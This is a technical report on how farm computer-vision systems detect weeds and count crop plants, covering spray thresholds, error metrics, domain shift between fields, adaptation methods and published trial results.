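# Auditing farm computer vision: failures in crop, weed and plant-counting systems, and who answers for them

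## How farm cameras find, count and treat plants

Farm computer vision uses cameras and machine-learning models to find, identify and count plants in a field. Its main commercial use is weed control. A sprayer carries cameras along its boom (the long arm that holds the nozzles), software picks out the weeds, and the nozzles open only above them. Other systems count seedlings after planting or map weeds from drone photographs. The software is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers feed it photographs in which people have marked the crop and the weeds, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the output matches the marks.

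The older practice is broadcast application, in which the sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* that weeds often emerge in patches, so a machine that can find the patches can leave the rest of the field unsprayed. This is called targeted application, and it suits herbicides that act on leaves. Residual herbicides work in the soil before weeds emerge, when a camera has nothing to detect. Some sprayers therefore carry two tanks and two booms, so that one boom can broadcast the residual product while the other sprays the emerged weeds in the same pass. K-State Extension Agronomy, part of Kansas State University's farm advisory service, recommends this arrangement to growers in its *Extension Agronomy eUpdate* (2026).

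### Bare soil and standing crops

Targeted spraying began decades ago on fallow, land that carries no crop for a season. Every green plant there is a weed, so the sensor only has to distinguish living plants from soil. The trade calls this "green-on-brown" spraying. One product, WEED-IT, shines red light on the ground and measures the fluorescence that chlorophyll gives off. According to K-State Extension Agronomy, optical sprayers of this type have detected more than 95% of weeds.

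Spraying among crops ("green-on-green") is much harder, because the software has to tell one green plant from another. Leaves hide each other, and a weed species can look different from one environment to the next. The John Deere sprayers that Avent and colleagues tested use separate models for fallow, soybean, corn and cotton.

Models also differ in what they output. A classification model gives one label to a whole image, such as the name of a species. A detection model draws a box around each plant and labels the box. A segmentation model labels every pixel, which gives the plant's outline as well as its position. A counting model produces a number, often by adding up detections. Farmers use it to get the stand count, the number of crop plants that have emerged in a given area, which helps them decide whether to replant.

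### From image to nozzle

Palmer amaranth is a troublesome weed in American soybean and cotton. If a sprayer is moving at 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) when its camera photographs a two-centimetre-tall seedling between two soybean rows, one metre ahead of the nozzle, the computers on the boom have about 0.15 seconds to complete the steps described below.

The model first assigns each pixel a probability of being weed, crop or neither. Suppose it gives the seedling's pixels a weed probability of 0.75. This score does not necessarily mean that three out of four such plants are weeds. The software treats a plant as a weed if its score is above the decision threshold. The operator adjusts this threshold with a control that Deere calls spray sensitivity, which has five levels. In the 2022 version that Avent and colleagues tested, the highest sensitivity corresponded to a threshold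 of 0.4, medium to 0.7 and lowest to 0.9, so higher sensitivity means a lower threshold and more spraying. The machine would spray the seedling at the highest and medium settings, but not at the lowest. When the researchers set the threshold to zero, it sprayed the whole area.

Once the system classifies a group of pixels as a weed, the processors work out the weed's location and open every nozzle whose droplets can reach it, given the type of nozzle tip and the nozzle's position at that moment. On the researchers' test sprayer, the nozzles were 38.1 centimetres apart, so the wetted patch was far larger than a two-centimetre seedling. A small weed that the model missed may still be sprayed because it stands next to a big one that the model found, so the share of weeds detected is not the same as the share treated. Avent and colleagues recorded weed density partly for this reason.

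A sprayer can also detect a weed correctly and still miss it if the spray is badly timed. K-State Extension Agronomy explains that wind, boom height and travel speed all shift where droplets land, so at higher speeds the nozzle has to stay open over a longer strip to be sure of hitting the target.

Commercial sprayers also have a fallback mode that returns the boom to broadcast application when the system has problems, which protects weed control but loses the herbicide saving. One trigger is a very large area of green in the image. In a 2023 Kansas State trial of ONE SMART SPRAY, a system from a joint venture of Bosch and BASF, the sprayer also defaulted to broadcast when the leaves of tall corn closed over the gap between the rows and the cameras could no longer see it clearly.

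### How to score a system

When the system flags a plant as a weed, the result is a true positive if the plant is a weed and a false positive, or false alarm, if it isn't. A weed that the system fails to flag is a false negative, or miss. The standard scores, precision and recall, combine these counts. Precision is the share of flagged plants that are weeds, and recall is the share of weeds that the system flags.

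Imagine a small plot with 5,000 plants, of which 4,900 are soybean and 100 are weeds. At a low threshold the system flags 120 plants, and 90 of them are weeds. Precision is 90/120, or 75%, and recall is 90/100, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 = 0.818

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so F1 is high only when both are high. Now the operator turns the sensitivity down, which raises the threshold. The system flags only 75 plants, 72 of them weeds.

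| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plants flagged | 120 | 75 |
| Weeds found | 90 | 72 |
| Weeds missed | 10 | 28 |
| Soybean plants flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Precision | 75% | 96% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |
| F1 | 81.8% | 82.3% |

The two settings have nearly equal F1 scores, with the higher threshold half a point ahead, but the higher threshold misses nearly three times as many weeds. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which a farmer rarely has reason to do.

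Accuracy, the share of all plants that the system labels correctly, is an even worse guide. A system that never flagged anything would miss every weed but still score 98% on this plot, because it would label all 4,900 soybean plants correctly.

Research papers on detection mostly report mAP@50, short for mean average precision at 50% overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 centimetres, one shifted sideways by 3 centimetres, share 70 square centimetres out of a combined 130, a ratio of 0.54, so the detection is correct. With a shift of 4 centimetres, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the detection counts as an error. Researchers then rank all boxes by the model's confidence and plot precision against recall as they work down the list. The area under that curve is the average precision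 for one class of plant, and mAP@50 is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

mAP@50 is a reasonable way to compare models in a laboratory, but it is only a rough guide to how well they would direct a sprayer. A box that is 4 centimetres off would make no difference to a nozzle that wets a strip tens of centimetres wide, though it could matter a great deal for a robot that cuts or burns individual weeds. mAP@50 also summarises performance over the whole range of confidence thresholds, while a sprayer in a field uses only one.

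### What each error costs

A missed weed keeps competing with the crop. If it survives to harvest, it is called an escape, and it can set seed and add to the weeds of later years. A second pass may catch it, but by then it may be too large for the herbicide to work reliably. Avent and colleagues warn that spraying these larger weeds, together with weaker doses on plants that the spray only partly covers, could speed up the evolution of herbicide resistance. Some of this harm comes in later seasons and is not included in the year's herbicide bill.

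The harm from a false alarm depends on the crop and the herbicide. Glyphosate and glufosinate are non-selective herbicides, which kill most green plants, but the soybean and cotton in those trials were resistant to both, and the corn was resistant at least to glyphosate. A false alarm over such a crop mainly wastes herbicide. In the Kansas State trial, targeted spraying saved $50 per acre in soybean and $17.41 in corn compared with broadcast spraying, averaged over three detection thresholds. A farmer would lose roughly that much if the system sprayed everything. False alarms may also reduce yield slightly. John Deere (2025) reports that soybean under targeted spraying showed less crop injury and yielded on average 2 bushels per acre more than soybean under broadcast spraying, in trials that it commissioned from universities and other outside researchers in seven states.

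Over a crop without the resistance trait, a non-selective product kills the plant that the system mistook for a weed.

These costs determine where the threshold should be set. In the invented plot, the lower threshold produces 10 misses and 30 false alarms, and the higher one 28 misses and 3 false alarms. Choosing the lower threshold therefore avoids 18 misses but adds 27 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss costs more than one and a half times as much as a false alarm. That is probably the case with a resistant crop and a weed that seeds heavily, but it may well not be if each false alarm kills a valuable vegetable plant. Manufacturers leave this choice to the operator. ONE SMART SPRAY labels its settings "Efficacy", "Balanced" and "Savings", and K-State Extension Agronomy describes the efficacy setting as accepting some false positives and the savings setting as having none.

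### Systems in use in late 2026

The largest published figures come from Deere & Company (John Deere), which launched its See & Spray system in 2021. In *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024), the company reported that the system was used on more than one million acres that season. For 2025, it reported more than five million acres (about two million hectares) and an average cut of nearly 50% in non-residual herbicide. On the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, division president Deanna Kovar told analysts that customers were using the system on "significantly more acres" than a year earlier, with savings above 50%. She also said that about one-third of the North American sprayers then on order included it.

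John Deere (2026) announced See & Spray Gen 2 in January for the 2027 model year. It supports wheat, barley and canola, works at up to 16 miles per hour, and has its cameras at the front of the machine, where dust interferes less. The new position also reduces unnecessary switches to broadcast spraying, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Deere expands spot spray system for small grains crops*. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) also reports higher-resolution cameras, new processors, and See & Scout, a function that will produce weed maps and corn stand counts from the same cameras. See & Scout will launch in 2027, according to MachineFinder's *John Deere Enhances See & Spray Technology*. Because Gen 2 has new cameras and processors, trial results from older versions, including the 2022 trials by Avent and colleagues, may not apply to it.

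Greeneye Technology sells a system that dealers can fit to existing sprayers. In an announcement that Salina Post published as *Greeneye Technology establishes North American headquarters in Salina* (2026), the company reported more than 500,000 acres across 12 US states in the 2026 season, eight supported crops, average savings of 81% on non-residual herbicide, and a "weed detection accuracy rate of over 98%". The company did not define that rate, which could be recall, precision or plain accuracy. The invented plot shows how little plain accuracy can mean.

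Weed maps separate detection from spraying. A drone photographs the field, software marks the weeds, and a sprayer follows the map later. The software doesn't have to finish in a fraction of a second, but new weeds may emerge between the flight and the spraying. Hill (2026), in *Horsch invests in spot- and patch-spraying technology*, reports that the sprayer maker Horsch has invested in Sam-Dimension, a German business that is developing AI-assisted weed maps.

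High herbicide savings are not evidence of accurate detection, because a sprayer uses little herbicide both when the field is clean and when it misses weeds. Savings also depend heavily on how weedy the fields were to begin with, so Greeneye's 81% and Deere's 50% do not show which system is better. Deere also ties its pricing to savings. Under a guarantee it introduced in 2025, customers pay $1 per fallow acre or $5 per in-crop acre when the technology delivers measurable savings, which the company counts in unsprayed acres.

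### Domain shift and audits

Domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it receives in use, for instance because the field, season, camera or weed species has changed. Researchers call the field that supplied the training images the source field and the field where the model is used the target field. Accuracy is often lower in the target field.

A good score on the developer's own images therefore does not guarantee that a sprayer will perform well on a particular farm. An audit checks a system's behaviour against stated requirements, using evidence that others can inspect. For example, a weed sprayer might be required to reach at least 95 of every 100 weeds taller than two centimetres in soybean at the medium setting. The evidence would include the marked weeds, how many of them the spray reached, the conditions on the day, and the software version.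 The version matters because, as Avent and colleagues note, an update can change the threshold behind a sensitivity setting without changing the setting's name on the operator's screen.

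## Why weed and crop recognition fails in a new field

A neural network that learns to separate weeds from crops will use any visual difference that works on its training images. For example, the weeds in the source field may be smaller than the crop or a darker green. If those differences shrink or reverse in the target field, the model still relies on them and makes more errors. A new field usually has different soil, light and weeds all at once, but experiments published since 2023 give a fair idea of which errors each kind of change tends to cause.

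### What changes between fields

The most obvious difference in a new field is the species. A model can assign a plant only to the classes in its training data, so it assigns an unfamiliar plant to one of them. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on photographs of Danish meadows to detect broad-leaved dock, a pasture weed. The photographs contained few large-leaved dandelions, and the models often classified such dandelions in Swiss meadows as dock. In images from one flight, most of the models also classified parts of a car as dock, a mistake that training had never penalised because the Danish images contained no cars. These errors are false alarms. The opposite error, a miss, occurs when a new weed looks more like the crop than the weeds in the training data did.

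The same species also changes as it grows. Many broadleaf weeds emerge with a pair of simple seed leaves and only later form the leaves that identify them. On one of the Swiss flights, made in very bright light while the plants were at an early stage, the best model found 44% of the image tiles that contained dock, compared with a median of 87% across all flights. People found the images hard too, and "unclear" labels outnumbered confirmed dock labels three to one.

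A plant's apparent size, the number of pixels it covers, depends on the camera's height, lens and sensor as well as on the plant. A two-centimetre seedling spans 20 pixels if each pixel covers one millimetre of ground, and about 60 if each covers a third of a millimetre. A network that learned to recognise leaf edges and veins at one of these scales may fail to recognise them at the other. Very small plants are easy to lose in the background, while a young weed seen from close up can cover as many pixels as a crop plant did in the training images.

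Light changes the colour of leaves and their contrast with the soil. An early robot trial shows how much this can matter even when the plants stay much the same. For *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)* (2024), Balabantaray, Behera and colleagues grew corn and Palmer amaranth in a greenhouse and took 660 phone photographs to train YOLOv7, a fast detection model. The model identified 93% of the Palmer amaranth in greenhouse photographs kept out of training. The researchers then grew a second batch of plants, lined up five tubs of it on a concrete pavement in direct sun, and sent a spraying robot carrying water over them.

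The outdoor scene was much brighter than the training images, and the researchers had to lower the decision threshold to 25%. The robot sprayed 24 of the 37 weeds in its best run and 21 and 22 in the other two. It never sprayed the corn, but in the best run it also sprayed 13 spots where nothing was growing, probably because the threshold was low. Balabantaray and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the light, but the robot also carried a different camera and had to move its nozzle to the right place, so light may not explain all of it.

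Soil and crop residue form the background in images of plants. Dark, wet soil gives a different contrast from pale, dry soil, and dead stalks from last year's crop can hide seedlings or resemble withered weeds. The typical error is to miss a weed by classifying it as background. In *Dual-task multi-species network design and training using advanced augmentation techniques*, Ford, Sadgrove and Paul (2025) found that in Australian pastures their networks rarely confused one weed species with another but often labelled weeds as background. A model can also come to depend on background features, such as a shadow beside the plant.

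A different camera changes the colour, sharpness and noise of the images. Mounting it at another height or angle also changes which parts of the plant are visible. A camera pointed at an angle from one metre up shows stems and the sides of leaves, while a drone camera pointed straight down shows mostly the tops of the leaves.

Precision can also collapse because weeds are rarer, even if the plants look the same as before. Suppose a model finds 90% of the tiles that contain dock and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. In a meadow where 1,000 of 10,000 tiles contain dock, it flags 900 tiles correctly and 90 wrongly, a precision of 91%. In a meadow of the same size with dock in only 10 tiles, it flags 9 correctly and about 100 wrongly, a precision of 8%. Precision measured on weedy fields is therefore a poor guide to how much herbicide the system will waste on clean ones.

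### The same crop in another field

Accuracy can fall steeply in a new field even when the crop stays the same. Weyler, Läbe and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization in Crop and Weed Segmentation for Precision Farming Robots*, trained a segmentation network on drone images of sugar beet near Bonn and tested it on sugar beet in Zurich and Stuttgart. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of the overlap ratio used in mAP@50, calculated here on the pixels of each class (soil, crop and weed). The network scored 0.92 in Bonn, 0.47 in Zurich and 0.62 in Stuttgart. Networks trained on the Zurich and Stuttgart fields scored 0.88 and 0.92 there, so those fields were not much harder to segment.

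The Bonn and Zurich images were both taken by drone at the same resolution, so neither the platform nor the resolution explains the drop in score. Much of the drop seems to have come from differences in the general look of the images. When the researchers trained on randomly altered copies of the Bonn images (data augmentation), the Zurich score rose from 0.47 to 0.77 without any Zurich images in the training set. In Stuttgart, where a ground robot had taken the images at three times the resolution, the same technique raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.67.

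To do better, Weyler and colleagues added unlabelled images from many other fields and labelled some of the pixels automatically. In sown fields, their software labelled the green pixels along the strongest crop row as crop. In uncultivated fields, it labelled all green pixels as weed. They also recoloured the Bonn images to match the colours of the other fields. Together, these steps raised the scores in both target fields to almost 0.8. The average over the three places rose from 0.67 to 0.68 with the automatic labels alone, to 0.75 with recolouring alone, and to 0.82 with both.

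Augmentation sometimes eliminates the performance gap between familiar and new conditions. Ford and colleagues divided their pasture images into two groups taken under different conditions, trained on one and tested on the other. With CutMix, which pastes irregular patches of one training image into another, they reached an mIoU of 0.897, the same as the best result when training and test images came from the same mixed pool. Their networks labelled blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which is precise enough to open the right spray nozzle but easier than tracing each plant's outline.

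Separating the effects of year, place and variety takes a large planned trial, and the clearest example tested the detection of flowers and pods on cowpea plants. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026) reports a mAP@50 of 74.6 on varieties the detector had not been trained on, in familiar environments. The score was about 65 when only the year changed, and between 50.6 and 60.8 when both place and variety were new. These figures may not carry over to weeds, but they suggest that a good test result in one season is weak evidence of performance in the next, even on the same farm.

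Larger differences between datasets produce larger drops in accuracy. Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, September 2026) trained a recent detector, YOLO26, on each of seven public weed datasets and tested it on all the others. They used a stricter version of mAP@50 that averages the score over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The mean score was 60.3 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 14.8 when they came from different ones. Some of this drop would not matter for spraying, because the stricter score penalizes loosely placed boxes and the seven groups of annotators followed different rules for drawing them. The highest score between different datasets was 56.2, for two that both contain Palmer amaranth.

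Zdraveska and colleagues also trained one model on all seven datasets together. It scored 89.0 on the cotton weeds, close to the 89.2 of a model trained on that dataset alone, but only 32.4 on robot images of maize and beans. It scored that low even though its training set included images from the same dataset, so the result does not measure performance in an unfamiliar field.

In an older study with a more favourable result, *Improved generalization of a plant-detection model for precision weed control* (2023), a YOLOv3 detector lost on average only 0.06 mAP, or 6 points on a 100-point scale, in new fields. The researchers drew on 25 smaller datasets that varied in region, soil, weeds, camera and light. The detector did better on new fields when the same number of training images came from more of these datasets. More images from the same datasets helped only if they added something new.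 A developer who can afford 10,000 labelled images would therefore do better to spread them over many farms and seasons.

### Four datasets and one detector

Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, measured how well a weed detector trained on one crop works on another, and compared several remedies. Two of their four datasets came from drone flights at 25 feet (7.6 metres) over weedy fields in the same part of Mississippi. One has 637 photographs of soybean with pigweed, cut into 1,628 square tiles, and the other has 590 new photographs of cotton, cut into 5,706 tiles. The third dataset, CoFly-WeedDB, has 207 images from a low-flying drone. The fourth, CottonWeedDet12, has 5,648 photographs taken at ground level, with 12 weed species that the researchers merged into a single class. All images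 reached the detector at a similar size in pixels, but the scale of the boxes around the weeds varied almost a thousandfold.

Every transfer used the same detector, a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. The table gives mAP@50 on the target dataset for transfers into soybean, cotton and CottonWeedDet12. "No adaptation" means that the researchers applied the source model unchanged. A dash means that they reported no score for that combination.

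| Source → target | No adaptation | Self-distillation | Adversarial alignment | 25 labelled tiles | All target labels | Trained on target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CoFly → soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | training failed | 62.9 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
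| CoFly → cotton | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → cotton | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| Cotton → CottonWeedDet12 | 31.8 | 42.3 | – | – | – | 94.5 |
| Soybean → CottonWeedDet12 | 18.8 | 36.9 | – | – | – | 94.5 |
| CoFly → CottonWeedDet12 | 14.3 | 6.3 | – | – | – | 94.5 |

A high score on images like the training data did not predict a high score on other images. The model trained on CottonWeedDet12 scored 94.5 on its own kind of images, the best such result in the table, but 6.0 on soybean and 1.5 on the drone images of cotton. The shared crop did not help, presumably because weeds look so different from the ground and from the air.

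Transfer also depended on direction. The cotton model kept three quarters of the attainable score on soybean (57.8 of 76.8), but the soybean model kept only a fifth on cotton (7.5 of 37.4). Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the successful transfers were between datasets with the same weeds or weeds of similar size. Similarity can't fully explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. The cotton set had three and a half times as many tiles, and its weeds were hard to find even for a model trained on them. Training on it may have forced the detector to learn finer distinctions that also worked in the easier soybean field, but the experiment did not test this.

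### Adapting a model without labels

A drone can take hundreds of photographs of the target field in one flight. Labeling them takes more work, because someone who knows the weeds has to draw a box around each weed. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to use the photographs without these labels, and Prabhakar and colleagues tested its two main forms.

Adversarial alignment adds a second, smaller network called a domain classifier. It receives the detector's features, the internal numbers with which the detector describes an image, and learns to tell whether they came from the source field or the target field. A component called a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before that signal reaches the detector. The classifier therefore gets better at telling the two fields apart, while the detector adjusts its features to make them harder to tell apart. The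 detector in effect minimises

detection loss − λ × domain-classification loss

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. If this succeeds, the features still describe weeds but no longer reveal which field they came from, and what the detector learned on the labelled source images should apply to the target.

The method can fail because it matches the overall mix of features without identifying which plants correspond to which. Suppose 30% of the regions in the source images contain weeds but only 5% of those in the target images do. The two mixes can match perfectly only if some of the target's crop or soil takes on the features of weeds, and the detector will then mistake it for weeds. Something similar may have happened between cotton and soybean, where alignment lowered the score from 57.8 to 42.8.

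Self-distillation uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts where the weeds are in the unlabelled target images, and the student learns to reproduce those predictions from versions of the images with parts masked out. After each training step, the teacher's values move slightly towards the student's:

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

with α close to 1. This slow average changes less from step to step than the student does, which makes its predictions steadier. If the teacher is mostly right about the target field, the student learns to recognise weeds under the new conditions. If the teacher consistently mistakes crop plants for weeds, the student learns that too.

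An agronomist could not have predicted from the teacher's starting accuracy whether self-distillation would help. It improved two of the three transfers into CottonWeedDet12 and quadrupled the score on the CoFly-to-soybean transfer, where the teacher started at only 4.1. But it lowered the score on the cotton-to-soybean transfer, where the teacher was better than in any other pair.

Prabhakar and colleagues ran both methods with default settings and note that a more careful search for settings might give better results. Comparing settings normally requires labelled target images, which the methods are meant to do without. The experiment already used some target labels, because the researchers saved the version of each adapted model, from any point in training, that scored best on labelled validation images from the target field. A farm with no labels could not make that choice and might do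 worse than the table suggests.

Weyler and colleagues had similarly mixed results with two methods that redraw the source images in the style of the target field. The methods raised the Zurich score from 0.47 to 0.69 and 0.73, but lowered the Stuttgart score from 0.62 to 0.59 and 0.57. The redrawn Stuttgart images looked unrealistic, which the researchers attribute to the difference in resolution. One of the networks adapted to Stuttgart also scored lower in Bonn, where it was first trained, falling from 0.92 to 0.49. A sprayer that works on several farms would need a separately adapted model for each, because adapting a model to one farm can make it perform worse on another.

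### Why 25 labelled tiles were enough for soybean but not for cotton

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a few labelled images from the target field, worked much better in soybean. Five labelled tiles raised the cotton model's score there from 57.8 to 66.7, and 25 raised it to 80.0, slightly above the 76.8 of a model trained on the soybean dataset alone. The models trained on CoFly and CottonWeedDet12 rose from about 5 to more than 60 with 25 tiles. With only five tiles, the result depended heavily on which five the researchers drew. The CottonWeedDet12 model's score averaged 40.9 across those draws, with a standard deviation of 11.4.

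In cotton, training on 25 labelled tiles barely helped. The soybean model's score rose from 7.5 to 9.4, and the other two models stayed below 9. Cotton was difficult even with the full training set, which brought no model above 43.2. But that difficulty can't be the only reason for the low scores, because the soybean model reached 35.1 with all the tiles, so it could learn much more from cotton images when it had far more than 25 of them.

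A few labels seem to be enough when the source model's features already separate weeds from crop, because the labels only have to show the model where the boundary lies in the new field. Otherwise the model has to learn new features, and 25 tiles seem to contain too few examples for that. Those tiles were also a smaller share of the dataset in cotton, at less than half a percent, than in soybean, at 1.5%. The study does not establish why the cotton weeds were so difficult. They may have been too small in the images, too similar to the crop from above, or inconsistently labelled.

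As with the adapted models, the researchers used labelled validation images from the target field to decide which version of each fine-tuned model to keep, so they needed more than 25 labelled images from that field. The 2023 study with 25 smaller datasets independently found that fine-tuning on as few as 25 images could remove the loss in a new field, depending on how much that field differed from the training set.

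### Large pretrained vision models

The detectors described so far started from networks trained on general photographs, in most cases with human labels. Newer vision models learn from far larger collections of unlabelled images. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, for example, learn to produce similar descriptions of differently altered copies of the same picture. A developer then trains a small network on top to recognise weeds. Because such a model is trained on a wide variety of scenes, it may work better in an unfamiliar field.

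The most detailed test comes from herbicide research trials. *Mitigating Domain Drift in Multi Species Segmentation with DINOv2* (Picon, Eguskiza and colleagues, 2025) compares how well DINOv2 and an older network, DeepLabV3, label each pixel in an image as background or one of 14 plant species. Both were trained on images taken with phones and cameras in Germany and Spain between 2018 and 2020. The researchers then tested them on images from 2023, taken with a different phone and camera in Germany, Spain and the United States, and on images from a drone six metres above the ground. The table gives the F1 scores for species.

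| Test images | DeepLabV3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out plots from the training period | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 2023, all countries | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 2023, Spain | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 2023, Germany | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 2023, United States | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Drone, all countries | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Drone, Spain | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Drone, Germany | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Drone, United States | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The rows for single countries help to separate the effects of these shifts. In Spain, where the year and the devices had changed but the country had not, DINOv2's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.81. In the United States, which had supplied no training images, it fell to 0.43. Germany was in between, probably because more than three quarters of the training-period images came from Spain. For this model, a new country lowered the score much more than a new year and new devices did, and the move to a drone lowered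 it a great deal everywhere. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 32 to 37 test images per country in 2023 and the weed species differed between countries.

Picon and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that most of the errors on drone images come from confusion between plants and soil. When they left the background class out of the scoring, the F1 for species rose from 0.44 to 0.53, still far below 0.87, so the model was also confusing one species with another. Proso millet, which was not among the 14 training species, scored zero. Pretraining also did little to improve recognition of herbicide damage. On the 2023 images, DINOv2 scored 0.40 at telling types of damage apart, compared with 0.35 for the older network.

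The researchers reduce the harm from such errors by letting the model give a less specific answer. They add up the probabilities of all species in a genus, then of all genera in a family, and so on. If the model gives one pigweed species a probability of 0.30, another pigweed 0.25 and goosefoot 0.35, goosefoot is the most likely species, but pigweed is the more likely genus, at 0.55. On the drone images, F1 rose from 0.44 for species to 0.68 for plant families and 0.88 for the division into broadleaf plants and grasses. These broader labels are useful in a herbicide trial but less useful for a sprayer, because soybean and pigweed are both broadleaf plants, and corn is a grass like many of its weeds.

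The dock experiment by Schrag and colleagues is a harder test in some ways, because the country, the camera, the height and the angle all changed together. The training images came from a ground robot on Danish dairy farms in 2021. The test images came from 15 drone flights at 12 metres over Swiss meadows between 2022 and 2024. Both sets had a resolution of about one millimetre per pixel, so apparent plant size hardly changed. The models classified tiles about half a metre wide by whether they contained dock.

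ResNets, a standard type of older network, reached a median F1 of only 0.15 to 0.2 across the flights. Fine-tuning them more thoroughly on the Danish images improved their scores on Danish images but not on Swiss ones. Moment matching, a form of unsupervised adaptation that penalises differences in the mean and spread of the features between fields, raised the median to 0.36. Treating each Danish location and date as a separate source with this method raised it to 0.45. The best DINOv3 model scored 0.81 without using any Swiss images in training. It was trained on the Danish images with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained values unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The 0.81 is probably somewhat optimistic, because this model was the best of many configurations on the Swiss images.

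The same model's precision also varied widely between flights, from 1.00 on one to 0.04 on another. On the worst flight, it found every tile with dock but raised about 24 false alarms for each correct detection, and large dandelions were a major cause. Precision was 0.21 or lower on four of the 14 flights that the researchers scored, so the good median would be of little use to a farmer whose meadow resembled one of those four. The researchers left out a fifteenth flight because the meadow contained no dock, although false alarms would waste the most herbicide relative to need in a meadow like that.

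Results for finding crops vary less across conditions. The model in *DepthCropSeg++* (2026), pretrained on a large collection of crop images, reached an mIoU of 93.1% overall, 86.9% at night and 90.1% on crop varieties absent from its training data. But it only has to separate the crop from everything else, which is easier than telling crop from weed and closer to the "green-on-brown" detection that sprayers have been able to do for decades.

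Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, could be even more flexible, because a user could switch to a new weed just by changing the question. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them without further training. The best scored 24.7% at locating plants and other objects, while a small YOLO11 detector trained on just 10 labelled images per class scored 37.5%. In classification, the best vision-language model chose the right answer from a list 54.9% of the time, while the small model was right 77.3% of the time. All eight models had to fit on a single graphics card, so the result does not extend to the largest commercial systems. The small model also had the advantage of training on images from the same datasets as the test images, which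 is further evidence of how much a few local labels help.

In a follow-up, *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the weakness. They froze the image encoders of several such models and trained only a linear classifier on their output. With the encoder from Google's Gemma 4, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.78 for plant species, close to DINOv3's 0.82. The encoder's output therefore contained the features needed to tell the species apart, and the models lost that information when producing a written answer. Adding guidance to the prompt that the model had written from its earlier successes and mistakes made species identification slightly worse and hardly changed detection. However, the researchers trained the classifier on labelled images from the same datasets they tested it on, so the experiment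 did not test whether a classifier trained in one field would work in another.

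## Why plant counts go wrong

A stand count falls by one when the model misses a crop plant and rises by one when it mistakes a weed for a crop plant. These errors can offset each other, so the total can be right even if the model was wrong about many individual plants. Counts can also go wrong when neighbouring plants merge into one green patch or when the same plant appears in a dozen drone photographs.

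### Detection and density maps

The most direct way to count plants is to detect each one and add up the detections. The total depends on the decision threshold and on how the software handles duplicates. Detectors often draw several boxes around one plant, so the software keeps the most confident box and deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount. When the leaves of two plants interlock, this step can delete the box around one of them.

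The other main method predicts a density map. People mark each plant in the training images with a single dot, which takes less work than drawing a box. The software spreads each dot into a small, smooth hill of values that add up to 1, so the map for an image with 40 plants sums to 40. The network learns to predict these maps from photographs, and the sum of a predicted map is the plant count. Two tangled plants are less of a problem for this method, because the network only has to predict values that sum to about 2 in that part of the image. But the map shows only roughly where each plant stands, so it is less useful for measuring gaps.

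A variant called local counting predicts the number of plants in each of many small, overlapping windows. The software spreads each window's count over its pixels, averages the values where windows overlap, and adds them all up. The TasselNet models, named after the male flowers at the top of a maize plant, work this way. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TasselNetV4* that local counting suits plants because their shapes vary so much. A smooth hill matches a bent or spreading plant poorly, whereas a window only has to contain the plant.

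### Three measures of counting error

Suppose a model predicts pᵢ plants in image i, the true number is cᵢ, and there are M images. Researchers mostly summarise the errors with these formulas:

bias = (1/M) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)

mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/M) × Σ |pᵢ − cᵢ|

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[(1/M) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²]

Bias keeps the sign of each error, so overcounts and undercounts offset each other. MAE averages the sizes of the errors, regardless of sign. RMSE squares the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. The table shows three invented counters on four plots of 100 plants each.

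| | Counts in the four plots | Bias | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter A | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Counter B | 90, 90, 90, 90 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counter C | 100, 100, 100, 60 | −10 | 10 | 20 |

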